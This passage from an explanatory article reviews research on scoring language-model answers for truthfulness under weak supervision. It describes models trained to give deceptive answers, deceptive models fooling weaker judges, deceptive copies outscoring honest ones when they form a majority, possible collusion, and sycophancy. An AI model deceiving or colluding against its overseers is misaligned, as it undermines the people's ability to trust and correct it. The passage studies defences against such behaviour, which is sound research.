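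Agreement between different models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing the answer with the most support from other models beat choosing one model's own most common answer. When DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the candidate answers, the gain was 20 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but only three to seven points on three other tests. The type of question may partly explain why these results differ from those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. Two models that both get a yes/no question wrong must give the same answer, but two that make unrelated errors in a calculation will seldom reach the same wrong number.

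These studies don't contradict the fall from 23% to 4%, because they combined answers from models that had not been trained to earn BTS scores. SmolLM3 already answered 97% of the questions correctly without pressure from a user. Making a model less sycophantic would not correct an error it makes with or without pressure, and Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve such an error.

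### Letting another model make the forecast

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, don't ask the respondents for forecasts. A separate model, which they call the expert, predicts one respondent's answer before and after reading another's. The second respondent scores:

ln(probability of the first answer after reading the second / its probability before)

For example, if the expert's probability for Ben's answer rises from 20% to 50% after it reads Ann's, Ann scores ln(0.5 / 0.2) = +0.92. If her answer misleads the expert and the probability falls to 10%, she scores −0.69. Qiu and colleagues repeat this for every pair of respondents. Because the expert can assign a probability to any text, the method works for explanations of several hundred words as well as for answers of "true" or "false".

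They tested it on 37,079 questions in subjects from mathematics to law. To see whether the scores could make a model more truthful, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly worked less well.

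A small expert can even be an advantage, because a weak model depends more on the answers it reads, which widens the gap between the scores for helpful and misleading answers. A strong expert can often work out the answer itself, so reading an honest answer adds little to its forecast. Direct grading is less reliable with a weak judge, because a strong model can fool it. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while the researchers' own method still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

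The scores are much less reliable for a single question. In 36 pairings of an expert with a model that answered once honestly and once deceptively, the honest answer scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. A score that resists deception can also be a poor general measure of correctness. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones (a correlation of −0.16), while a judge of the same size had a correlation of +0.24. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

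The proof that respondents do best by being honest again assumes a common prior. Qiu and colleagues show that this assumption can be dropped when the groups of experts and respondents are large and varied, though the incentive to be honest is then only approximate. Their proofs cover one respondent deceiving while the others are honest, so they don't rule out collusion.

In one experiment with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one, two or three of the copies were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones when they made up at least half of the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies usually scored higher, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a deceptive copy would on average have scored higher by switching to honesty. That is encouraging for training, where each answer is rewarded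 separately, but less so for a developer who wants to know which answers to trust. Copies of one model may also mislead in the same way without coordinating, because they had the same training.
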